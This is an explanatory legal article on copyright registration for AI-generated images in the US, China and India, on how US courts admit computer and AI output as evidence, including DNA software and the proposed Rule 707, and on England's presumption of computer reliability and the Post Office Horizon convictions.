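The case that tested the American rule began almost four years before image generators reached the general public. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture produced by a system he had built called the Creativity Machine. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) dates the application to 3 November 2018, and Knowing Machines' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* gives the same month, though some accounts say 2019.

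Thaler named the machine as the picture's only author and himself as the owner. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), he described the picture as "created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused to register it in August 2019 because it lacked a human author, and twice upheld that refusal, the second time in February 2022.

Thaler then sued. In August 2023 Judge Beryl Howell upheld the refusal and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025, relying on the wording of the Copyright Act rather than on the Constitution. Several of the Act's provisions make little sense if the author is a machine, because they base the length of copyright on the author's lifetime, pass some rights to the author's widow or children, and require applicants to give the author's nationality or domicile.

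On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* reports that a group of professors had wanted the justices to take the case and overturn the rule, while two conservative organisations had wanted them to take it and confirm the rule for the whole country. The appeals court's judgment stands, but federal courts in other regions don't have to follow it, because declining to hear a case sets no precedent.

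The judgment settled that a machine cannot be a work's sole author. It left open how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had told the Office that no person contributed anything. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and run the machine, but the courts held that he had given up that argument. They therefore never decided whether building and running a picture-making program can make someone an author, although the Office had accepted a similar claim from Noll in the 1960s.

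### A comic book and a prize-winning picture

In September 2022 the US Copyright Office received two registration applications that didn't mention that the applicants had used Midjourney, a service that turns text prompts into pictures.

The U.S. Copyright Office registered Kristina Kashtanova's comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but started proceedings to cancel the registration when it discovered that the images were AI-generated. Kashtanova explained that making them had taken trial and error with "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. In February 2023 the Office issued a narrower registration, which it later summarised in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The new registration covered the text and the way Kashtanova had selected the images and arranged them with the text. It did not cover the images themselves, although Kashtanova's own edits to them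 could be protected. A rival publisher therefore can't reprint the pages, but could probably copy an unedited picture from a panel and sell it as a poster.

Jason Allen wanted more than that. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* had won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair, and press coverage alerted the Office to his use of Midjourney. When an examiner asked how he had made it, Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He had it produce variations on one he liked, and eventually accepted one of those. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with another AI program. He wouldn't reveal his prompts because he said that would be like explaining a magic trick.

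The examiner saw new creative work in Allen's edits and offered to consider registering them if he disclaimed the Midjourney image, meaning he would state on the form that his claim excluded it. Allen declined because he claimed the whole picture. The Office issued its final refusal in September 2023. It maintains that he could probably have registered his own changes, so the dispute is about the Midjourney image he edited.

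### Why the Office thinks prompts give too little control

The Office set out its general position in registration guidance in March 2023, about six months after Allen applied, and in a longer report in January 2025. The Office starts from the rule that copyright does not cover ideas, so the author is normally the person who turns an idea into a fixed expression.

American courts had often applied this rule to people who got others to do the work. One court held that a woman who told programmers what her employer's software should do, but wrote none of the code, was not an author. A builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan lost on similar grounds. But a man who assembled a set of maps and directed a printer in detail could be the author of the composite map, because the printer only carried out his instructions. Whether someone who writes prompts is an author depends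 on which of these people they most resemble.

The Office thinks they resemble the builder, and cites Midjourney's behaviour as evidence. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pictures of green ceramic owls that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. In its instructions, Midjourney told users that asking for a party with no cake would probably produce a cake. It also advised them to keep prompts short and warned that the program would randomise whatever they left out.

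The Office reasons that if the same words can lead to such different pictures, the words cannot have determined any one of them. Allen offers his 624 attempts as a measure of his creative work, but the Office sees them as further evidence that he couldn't make the program draw what he wanted and had to keep trying until he liked the result. The effort itself doesn't help him, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone does not qualify a work for copyright.

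This is a good argument about the Midjourney of 2022, but it may not apply to later tools. The U.S. Copyright Office concedes that the case does not concern models released from early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. It also notes that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how the program handled the last one. With a newer model, a user can keep a picture and ask only for a red dress, then for a lamp further to the left. After fifty such changes, the user's role seems much closer to that of the man with the maps. The Office left room for this in its 2025 report by limiting its conclusion about prompts to "current generally available technology".

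### What applicants can protect and what they must declare

The Office based its 2025 report on 10,000 comments, about half of which addressed whether AI output can be copyrighted. The vast majority of these commenters agreed that existing law was adequate and that purely machine-made material should stay unprotected. Commenters disagreed about works made partly by a person and partly by a machine, and many asked for clearer rules. The Office continued to judge such works case by case, but it described several ways a person could obtain protection.

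An artist who feeds a drawing into an AI system can keep the copyright in whatever parts of the drawing remain perceptible in the result. An author can hold copyright in the selection and arrangement of machine-made material, as Kashtanova did. Someone who edits a generated image can hold copyright in the edits if they are creative enough on their own.

In the Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026), the artist talks about registering his work. Keirsey took the idea of arrangement further in *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, generating a picture and then regenerating selected parts of it, about 35 times in all. The Office first refused to register the work, but it registered the selection and arrangement in January 2025, after he supplied a time-lapse video of the process. A program had made every fragment, as it had made Allen's image, but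 Keirsey decided which fragments to combine and where to put them, while Allen had chosen among complete images. The distinction follows from the ordinary law on compilations, though it probably seems a fine one to artists who work in both ways.

The duty to disclose applies only when a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, and applicants needn't list the tools or work out what share each one produced. The Office treats this as an old duty because, since at least 1909, its forms have asked applicants to separate new material from old. Someone who registers an illustrated edition of a public-domain novel, for example, must exclude the novel. The duty exists because courts presume that a registered copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true. A certificate for the whole of Allen's picture would therefore have made it easier for him to sue over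 parts he had not created.

The Office said in January 2025 that it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, and a year later it said thousands. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology site, put the number at more than 7,000 in a timeline of legal events that spring. That would be roughly one in every two hundred applications since the guidance came out. More applicants than that probably used AI for more than a trivial part of their work, although many applications cover photographs, older works and other material that didn't require AI.

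### The lawsuits still to be decided

Allen sued the Office in a Colorado federal court in September 2024. In August 2025 he asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, according to McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*. The Office made the same request in January 2026. Both sides had finished their written arguments by the spring, but Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported on 7 July that the case was still undecided.

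IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) predicts that the ruling will probably be the first to directly address how much human direction is enough. The judge must interpret the Copyright Act independently but defer to the Office on the facts, and could uphold the refusal without deciding how much direction is enough, simply because Allen would not disclaim material that he plainly had not drawn. If Allen wins, the Office will probably have to reconsider his application, since courts in such cases do not normally order a registration.

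Ankit Sahni, an Indian lawyer, filed a second suit in California on 8 May 2026. He had photographed a sunset and used the AI painting app RAGHAV to render the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office repeatedly refused to register the result, *Suryast*, because it found that the app had generated the expressive elements. According to IP & Media Law Updates, his facts are stronger than Allen's because he began with his own photograph and it is unclear what he should disclaim.

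Sahni's photograph helps his case, because the 2025 report protects human work that remains perceptible in AI output. But he already owns the copyright in the photograph, so what he would gain from registration depends on who authored the swirling brushwork. A prompt asking for the style of a famous painting is little more than an idea, which copyright doesn't protect. He may still be right that the Office examined his picture too mechanically.

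### Different answers in China and India

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a user of an image generator in a case with facts similar to Allen's. A man surnamed Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion and posted it online, and a blogger used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li was the author because his choice of prompts and settings, and the adjustments he made after seeing early results, reflected his own aesthetic judgment. It ordered the blogger to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, about $70.

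Later Chinese courts required more proof. In a case publicised in 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, rejected a claim over Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. The designer had no original records of making them and could not reproduce them from his prompts. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim from a user whose only evidence was a later re-enactment of the process. These courts did not abandon the principle of the 2023 ruling, but users now have to keep evidence of the creative choices behind a picture.

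Indian law, much like Britain's section 9(3), defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created". Thaler applied there to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the same picture as in the United States, but this time he named DABUS, another of his AI systems, as the author. He said DABUS had made the picture without a prompt, after training on his photographs, thesaurus entries and English sentences.

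India's Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, rejected Thaler's application in August 2026, but for a very different reason from the American one. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that Pandit accepted that a work generated by AI could be original. He found that Thaler had caused this work to exist, because Thaler had designed the system and chosen its training method and inputs. Thaler could apparently have obtained an Indian copyright by naming himself as the author, but he would not agree to that unconditionally.

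Pandit's order is a rare application of this kind of rule to generative AI, and it addresses originality, which remains uncertain in Britain. It is less helpful to ordinary users, because if designing and training the system made Thaler the author, then the author of a Midjourney picture might be the company rather than the person who typed the prompt. In *Who owns the machine's imagination?*, Mishra (2026) reads Indian law as more favourable to users who contribute enough skill and judgment, and cites Sahni's *Suryast* as an example. The Indian office registered it with the program RAGHAV as co-author, then withdrew RAGHAV's status and left Sahni as the sole author.

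India's position may change again because Thaler has appealed, with Sahni as one of his lawyers. Thyagarajan, in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*, reports that on 26 November 2026 the court asked the Registrar to respond and scheduled the next hearing for March 2027.

Patent offices had already had a similar dispute with Thaler. From 2018 he filed applications in many countries for a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. The American, British and European offices refused them. A US appeals court upheld the American refusal in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the British one in 2023. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its office doesn't examine whether an invention deserves one. An Australian judge also sided with Thaler that year, but an appeal court reversed the decision. In 2024 Germany's highest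 civil court accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The German court, like the Indian Registrar, was willing to protect the result if the application named a person instead of the machine.

### A stable principle or a double standard?

The US Copyright Office and its supporters see the American decisions as applying an old principle to a new tool. They start with *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court protected a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, arranged the costume and draperies, and controlled the light. The Office's approach to chance music in the 1960s is also consistent with this view.

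But the principle has become more definite since 1965, when Kaminstein's question left open who authors a work that a person conceives and a machine executes. In its brief against Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office argues that an author must both conceive and execute the work. Allen complains that the Office turned a Register's musings into a legal requirement, while the Office says that Kaminstein merely restated settled law. The commissioning cases support the Office on the law, but the Office needed them because the 1965 question alone did not rule out authorship for people like Allen.

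Critics also say the Office is stricter with AI users than with photographers. A tourist who points a phone at a church and presses a button gets a copyright, even if the best thing in the picture is a bird that flew past by chance. Allen cites a 1951 decision in which the court suggested that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accident as his own. The Office answers that the slip still came from the engraver's hand, whereas Midjourney's picture did not come from Allen's hand. It adds that a photographer owns only what the photographer contributed. In 2013 an appeals court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them.

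That answers the point about accidents better than the point about photographers. The photographer didn't have to disclaim the church to register the picture. The Office can reasonably say that anyone can see a photographer did not build a church, while nobody can tell by looking which parts of Allen's picture came from Midjourney. This justifies asking Allen for a disclaimer, but it doesn't explain why a moment's thought about framing is enough for a photographer when weeks of choosing among images do not count. The critics are right that the law requires very little of photographers, but that could equally be a reason to require more.

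The complaint that the rule rewards concealment is harder to answer, because an applicant who discloses AI material gets a narrower right than one who hides it successfully. Thaler disclosed that a machine had made his picture and spent more than seven years trying to register it, without success. Kashtanova didn't mention Midjourney and held a full registration until the Office found out. Allen might have got one too if his picture had not been famous.

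Hiding the use of AI is riskier for works that make money. A registration matters most when its owner sues, and the defendant can then demand to see how the owner made the work. If the owner knowingly left out something that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse the claim, the court can disregard the registration. But most works never reach a court, and an undeserved registration can still deter people who cannot afford to challenge it.

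## When do American courts trust what a computer produces?

In 1965, Nebraska's Supreme Court had to decide whether a computer printout could be used as evidence. In *Transport Indemnity v. Seib*, an insurance company was suing a customer, Seib, for unpaid premiums. Its evidence included a printout of his account, which its computer kept on magnetic tape. Seib objected that the printout was hearsay and that the company had produced it for the trial, not in the ordinary course of business.

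The court admitted the printout. It treated the tape as the real business record because staff had added to it daily under a fixed routine, and it saw no harm in printing the contents later. The company's director of accounting laid the foundation (the preliminary evidence a court requires before it will consider an exhibit) by describing how information entered the machine and what the machine did with it.

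In *King v. State ex rel. Murdock Acceptance* (1969), Mississippi's Supreme Court held that a finance company could use printouts as evidence of what customers owed, without calling the employees who made the entries, if it met three conditions. The computer had to be standard equipment, staff had to have made the entries in the regular course of business at or near the time of the events, and a witness had to satisfy the judge that the sources of the information and the method of preparing it were trustworthy.

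These courts responded faster than the Copyright Office because a judge must decide the case at hand. Their first written position was also their first binding rule, at least within one state. But neither court required anyone to examine the program. They trusted the records mostly because the business itself relied on them. That is a decent reason to trust a customer's balance, since customers who are billed wrongly will soon complain, but a much weaker reason to trust software whose errors harm someone other than the business using it.

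### The federal rules of 1975

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975 and became the model for most states, covered computer records under the business-records exception. That exception, Rule 803(6), applied to a "data compilation, in any form", which its drafters explained included computer storage. A witness familiar with the record-keeping had to show that the information came from someone with knowledge, at about the time of the event, and that the organisation regularly kept such records. The judge could still exclude a record if its source or method of preparation looked untrustworthy.

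Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the product of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it gives an accurate result. The drafters had X-rays in mind as well as computers, and *Seib* was among the computer cases they cited.

A party can authenticate computer output by showing that the process behind it produces an accurate result. The usual low threshold for authentication applies, so the party need not persuade the judge that the process works. The rule lists this as one of several example methods, so a party may choose another. Since 2017, a party has been able to use a qualified person's written certificate instead of a live witness.

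### Why a machine's output is not hearsay

The business-records exception assumes that a person entered the information in a computer's records. In *State v. Armstead* (1983), Louisiana prosecutors tried to prove that Armstead had made obscene phone calls by using a printout from the phone company's computer, which had traced the calls automatically. The state's Supreme Court held that the printout was not hearsay because it did not contain a person's statement. The court reasoned that a human witness may lie or misremember, but a machine cannot consciously misrepresent anything and gives misleading data only if it is not working properly.

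A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to a map in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Border agents had arrested the defendant near the Mexican border, and he said he was still on the Mexican side at the time. One agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a GPS device. At trial, the government showed a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack on the American side, labelled with those coordinates.

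The court said that a tack placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay, because it would have been a person's statement about where the arrest took place. But when a user types in coordinates, the program places the tack. The court accepted that this tack had been placed that way, and held that a program's placement of a tack is not a person's statement. It recognised that machines can malfunction and that people can tamper with them, but it treated these as authentication issues, and the defendant had not objected on that ground.

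This reading of the hearsay rule is sound, since the rule concerns people's statements, but it removes one safeguard and leaves only the low threshold of Rule 901. The *Armstead* court was also too optimistic about machines. A program can run exactly as its programmers intended and still produce misleading results, because they chose a poor method or never tested it on the kind of data in the case. A lawyer would look for such flaws in a human expert's work through cross-examination, which isn't possible with a program.

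### Software that interprets mixed DNA

The gap is most serious when a program draws a conclusion that a person could not reach unaided. A DNA sample from a door handle or a gun may contain traces from several people. Their genetic markers overlap, and some may be too faint to show up. Since the 2000s, laboratories have used software to interpret such mixtures. The best-known programs are TrueAllele, from the American company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, developed by government scientists in New Zealand and Australia.

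The programs try out many combinations of genetic profiles and work out how well each would explain the laboratory's data. They report a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(data | the suspect contributed) ÷ P(data | an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. It does not mean that the odds of guilt are a million to one. The figure depends on the program's assumptions, such as how many people contributed and how often a marker fails to appear.

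Programs that make different assumptions can give different answers about the same DNA sample. In a 2016 murder case in northern New York, TrueAllele's analysis of a sample was inconclusive, but STRmix's supported the prosecution. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and the defendant, Oral Hillary, was acquitted.

Defence lawyers have often asked to see the source code. Developers reply that it is a trade secret and that running the program on DNA samples from known contributors is a better test. Courts have disagreed. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court let TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, keep the code secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to it under confidentiality terms, although Cybergenetics had argued that one person would need eight and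 a half years to read its 170,000 lines. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court held that the defendant had no right to confront the code as a witness and that questioning TrueAllele's creator was enough.

Tests on known samples usually reveal more about accuracy than reading code does, as the developers say, but they cover only the conditions that someone thought to try. In 2016, in a federal case in New York, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the city's laboratory to disclose the code of its own DNA program. A defence expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without alerting the user. The laboratory stood by its results, and the discovery did not prove them wrong, but outsiders could not have questioned the practice earlier because they did not know about it.

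### What Rule 707 would require

Judge Caproni now sits on the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. The committee took up AI in 2023 and agreed in November 2024 to draft a rule on machine-generated evidence. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave a program's conclusions about DNA as an example of what the rule might cover.

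The committee started with Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses. Before an expert gives an opinion, the judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. An expert who relies on an AI system must meet this test. But a party might offer the system's output alone, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button", as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) put it when discussing facial recognition. In those cases Rule 702 does not clearly apply, so a party could avoid the test by leaving out the expert.

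Under the proposed Rule 707, a judge could admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert only if it met the requirements of Rule 702. The proposal covered evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it, and it exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments." Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* cites the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report, which a patient suing for malpractice might use to show that a doctor had missed something.

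Rule 707 would have done less about the DNA disputes than this history suggests. Prosecutors normally present DNA results through an expert, so Rule 702 already applies, and the harder problem is that the expert may not know how the program works. Rule 707 would not give the defence a right to the source code, but in its later explanatory note the committee does tell judges to consider whether opponents and independent evaluators have access to the system, for instance through research licences.

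### Why not change Rule 901(b)(9)?

The committee could instead have rewritten the rule that already covers computer processes. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, proposed replacing the word "accurate" in Rule 901(b)(9) with "valid and reliable". A valid process measures what it is supposed to measure, and a reliable one does so consistently. A party that acknowledged its evidence came from AI would also have to describe the training data and the program and show that they had worked properly in that case.

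Under their approach, a judge would not have to decide whether a piece of output resembles expert opinion, which is a practical advantage. Its weakness is the low standard of proof, because a party could satisfy even a stricter version of Rule 901(b)(9) with just enough evidence for a jury to accept.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules therefore chose a separate rule, Rule 707, under which the judge must be persuaded. The committee explains in its draft note that output that passes Rule 707 would automatically pass Rule 901(b)(9), but not the other way round. Rule 901(b)(9) would remain the main test for output that is nothing like an expert's opinion, such as a call log. The committee had amended Rule 702 as recently as 2023, and it decided not to extend that rule to machines.

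### Support and opposition

The Advisory Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment on the proposed rule, with only the Department of Justice against. The Standing Committee, which supervises it, agreed in June, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, 27 opposed the rule, 27 supported it with changes, and only three supported it as written.

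The main dispute was over whether the problem exists yet. The Department of Justice maintained that hardly anyone offers AI conclusions without an expert and that judges can already demand one. In a 13-page letter described in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026), the Department predicted that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist". The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

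Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May 2026 that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She said that a plain copy of a phone's contents, made with the data-extraction tool Cellebrite, may not need an expert. But if investigators feed the contents into an AI tool that infers who is connected to whom, she said, the result is an opinion. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that under current rules a judge could admit that kind of analysis through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

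Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since prosecutors often offer this evidence and defenders have to answer it. The shortage of reported cases supports the department's argument less than it might seem to, because when a party offers AI output through an ordinary witness and nobody objects, there is usually no ruling to report. Most federal defendants also plead guilty, so no court tests the evidence against them. The supporters have shown that the gap exists in law, but they have offered examples rather than any measure of how often it matters.

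Other critics feared that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-oriented legal group, argued that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The critics worried that a rule on offering AI output without an expert might look like permission to do so. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this." She is right about the law, but a rule could still make lawyers more aware of the option.

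The wording drew the widest criticism. "Machine-generated" could cover emails, faxes and data extracted from phones, and it was unclear what counted as a simple scientific instrument. Some commenters also objected to applying Rule 702's test to machines, since it was written for people. One submission, quoted in testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), called for standards "custom-made" for machines. The committee rejected that idea because courts would then apply one test to AI output presented by an expert and a different test to the same output presented without one.

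### The revised draft

By May 2026 the committee had a new version, which applies to "artificial intelligence". Using words from a 2020 statute, it defines the term as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. The new version drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires fair notice to the other side. It does not cover facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

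The most important change would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can describe the system's training and show that its error rate is low.

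This largely answers the fear that the rule would make machine output easier to admit. It does not fully solve the cross-examination problem, because the expert might satisfy the judge before trial and never appear before the jury. LCJ, which represents corporations and their defence lawyers, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can meaningfully test the evidence in that case. In its own note, the committee calls the lack of cross-examination a concern and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

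The new definition may also be too narrow. An ordinary program with a faulty formula can be as wrong as an AI system, and the accounting software behind England's Post Office convictions was ordinary. Roth had suggested "computer-generated conclusions", which would leave out emails but cover conclusions from any kind of software. That wording seems better, because the risk comes from people treating the output as an expert's opinion, whatever technique produced it.

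### Deepfakes and the October conference

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. Its members preferred the revised draft but wanted to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers first. At its June meeting, the Standing Committee sent on only one evidence rule for final approval, on the use of witnesses' past convictions, according to its *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026).

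The committee planned to discuss Rule 707 in the autumn together with a draft rule on deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images passed off as genuine). Under this draft, Rule 901(c), a party alleging a deepfake would need to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that AI had fabricated the item. The side offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. At present, a witness who recognises the people in a video can be enough to get it before the jury, even though a good fake would fool that witness.

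In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered a deepfake challenge. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has responded by preparing a draft, Rule 901(c), to hold in reserve until it sees a need. This is a sensible way to respond faster, but it saves only the drafting time. The committee calculated that even if it had published the rule in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

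Rule 707 is now further off. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest possible start more than three years away, at least six years after the committee began work on AI. AI systems will have changed a great deal by then. The department gave this as a reason to wait, but AI will keep changing, so the same reason could delay any rule on AI indefinitely.

The committee scheduled its meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston. The next day, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reported that AI developers were also warning about fabricated evidence. The latest known decision on Rule 707 dates from May. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers, slow rule-making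 and how to define AI. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027.

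## What followed when England stopped requiring proof that a computer worked?

England's former rule on computer evidence covered almost any document a computer produced, so it was broader than America's proposed Rule 707. Parliament repealed the English rule in 1999, while the Post Office was installing a new accounting system called Horizon in its branches.

The rule began in the civil courts with the Civil Evidence Act 1968, which let a party rely on a computer-produced document if the organisation regularly used the computer for that kind of information and either the computer had been operating properly or any fault had not affected the contents. A signed certificate from someone responsible for running the computer was normally enough to prove this.

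Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set a similar test for criminal trials. The party relying on a computer-produced document also had to show there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. A certificate could again be enough, but anyone who knowingly signed a false one committed a crime. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) describes section 69 as reversing the older presumption that machines work.

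### A store detective and a till roll

In practice, courts required very little proof that a computer worked. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shopper accused of stealing from Marks & Spencer said she had paid for the goods. A store detective went through the till rolls and found no matching sale. The detective said there had been no trouble with the central computer connected to the tills, but admitted that she did not understand how it worked.

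The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that section 69 applied to the till rolls and that the detective's evidence satisfied it. Lord Griffiths thought an expert would very rarely be necessary. A witness only had to know what the computer was supposed to do and be able to say that it was doing so. This test was reasonable for a till, but it gave little protection against faults that an ordinary user could not see.

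The Lords narrowed the section again in 1997, in a drink-driving case where the clock in a breath-testing machine was more than an hour slow. They held that a fault mattered only if it affected how the machine had processed the information in dispute, and the slow clock had not affected the alcohol reading.

### Why the Law Commission wanted repeal

The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It argued that the section did not address the main source of error, because most computer errors were either immediately obvious or came from people entering wrong data. Computers were also becoming too complex for anyone to certify in full. A party might need a printout from somebody else's computer and have no way to prove that the computer had worked. The section was also inconsistent, since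 it covered a printout offered as evidence but not the same printout when an expert relied on it to form an opinion. Parliament had already repealed the equivalent rule for civil cases in 1995.

The Commission saw that a defendant who knew nothing about a machine might struggle to produce evidence of a fault. It said courts should not expect more evidence than someone in that position could produce, so very little might be enough.

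Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says that the Commission's conclusions were wrong. The Commission was seriously mistaken to believe that errors are usually obvious, because a software fault may appear only in rare conditions and still produce a plausible balance. But it had good reason to think that section 69 did little, given what courts had accepted in *Shephard*.

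The repeal took effect in April 2000. Courts had long presumed that mechanical devices such as speedometers and traffic lights were working properly unless there was evidence that they weren't, and they now applied the same presumption to computers.

### How the burden reaches the defendant

Formally, the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But suppose a shop's accounting system shows £20,000 more than the cash in the safe, and the prosecution accuses the manager of theft. The prosecutor can produce the accounts without calling a witness to say the program works, because the court presumes it does. If the manager can point to evidence of a possible fault, the prosecution must prove the system was working. If the manager can't, the court treats the missing £20,000 as a real loss, and the trial becomes about who took it. A manager who truthfully says "I don't know" may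 then sound evasive.

The manager needs error logs, records of software changes and perhaps the code, all of which belong to the shop's owner or its supplier. The defence can ask for them but must usually explain what it wants and why, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the system's records. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the system. The Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti goes further in the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), republished by Parallel Parliament, saying that in some cases the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof.

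### The Horizon convictions

Sub-postmasters are mostly self-employed people who run local post offices under contract. The Post Office made them repay shortfalls in their accounts and prosecuted many of them itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Fujitsu ran Horizon and held most of the technical records.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous eleven years. The charges were theft, fraud and false accounting. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting, often hoping to avoid a theft charge or prison.

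Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, where auditors found a shortfall of about £74,000 in 2008. She admitted false accounting to hide the shortfalls but denied theft and blamed Horizon. Her lawyers asked several times for further disclosure about the system, according to infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*, and tried to have the case stopped because they had not received enough. At her trial in October 2010, a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison.

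Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer had received a document about a newly discovered Horizon bug that caused errors in branch accounts. The bug affected a later version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so it could not explain her losses. But the document would have helped her challenge the claim that the system was reliable, and her lawyers never saw it.

More than 500 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, later sued the Post Office as a group with outside funding. This gave them access to Fujitsu's log of known errors and an expert with time to study it, both of which individual defendants had lacked. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls on numerous occasions and that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts from outside the branch without the sub-postmaster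 knowing. One bug left a screen open after a user had recorded a delivery of cash, so pressing the key again recorded the delivery again. In one branch, this turned an £8,000 delivery into £32,000 in the accounts, £24,000 more than the branch had received.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, but upheld three in which it found that Horizon data had not been essential. More than 100 appeals had succeeded by the time Parliament intervened, according to a minister quoted by Parallel Parliament (2026). An Act of May 2024 quashed most of the remaining convictions at once. By the end of January 2026, more than 11,300 people had received a total of over £1.4 billion in redress. Many of them had lost money or their business without being prosecuted.

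The Act did not cover cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefit fraud. In July 2026 the department faced criticism for delays in reviewing those cases (Flinders, 2026, *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*).

### Would section 69 have prevented them?

Critics of the presumption think it was a central cause. Academics from the research project PROBabLE Futures argue that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that systems are reliable, citing the sub-postmasters' inability to rebut the presumption. The jump from 90 convictions to more than 900 seems to support the critics, but Horizon and the repeal arrived at almost the same time, so the figures cannot separate their effects.

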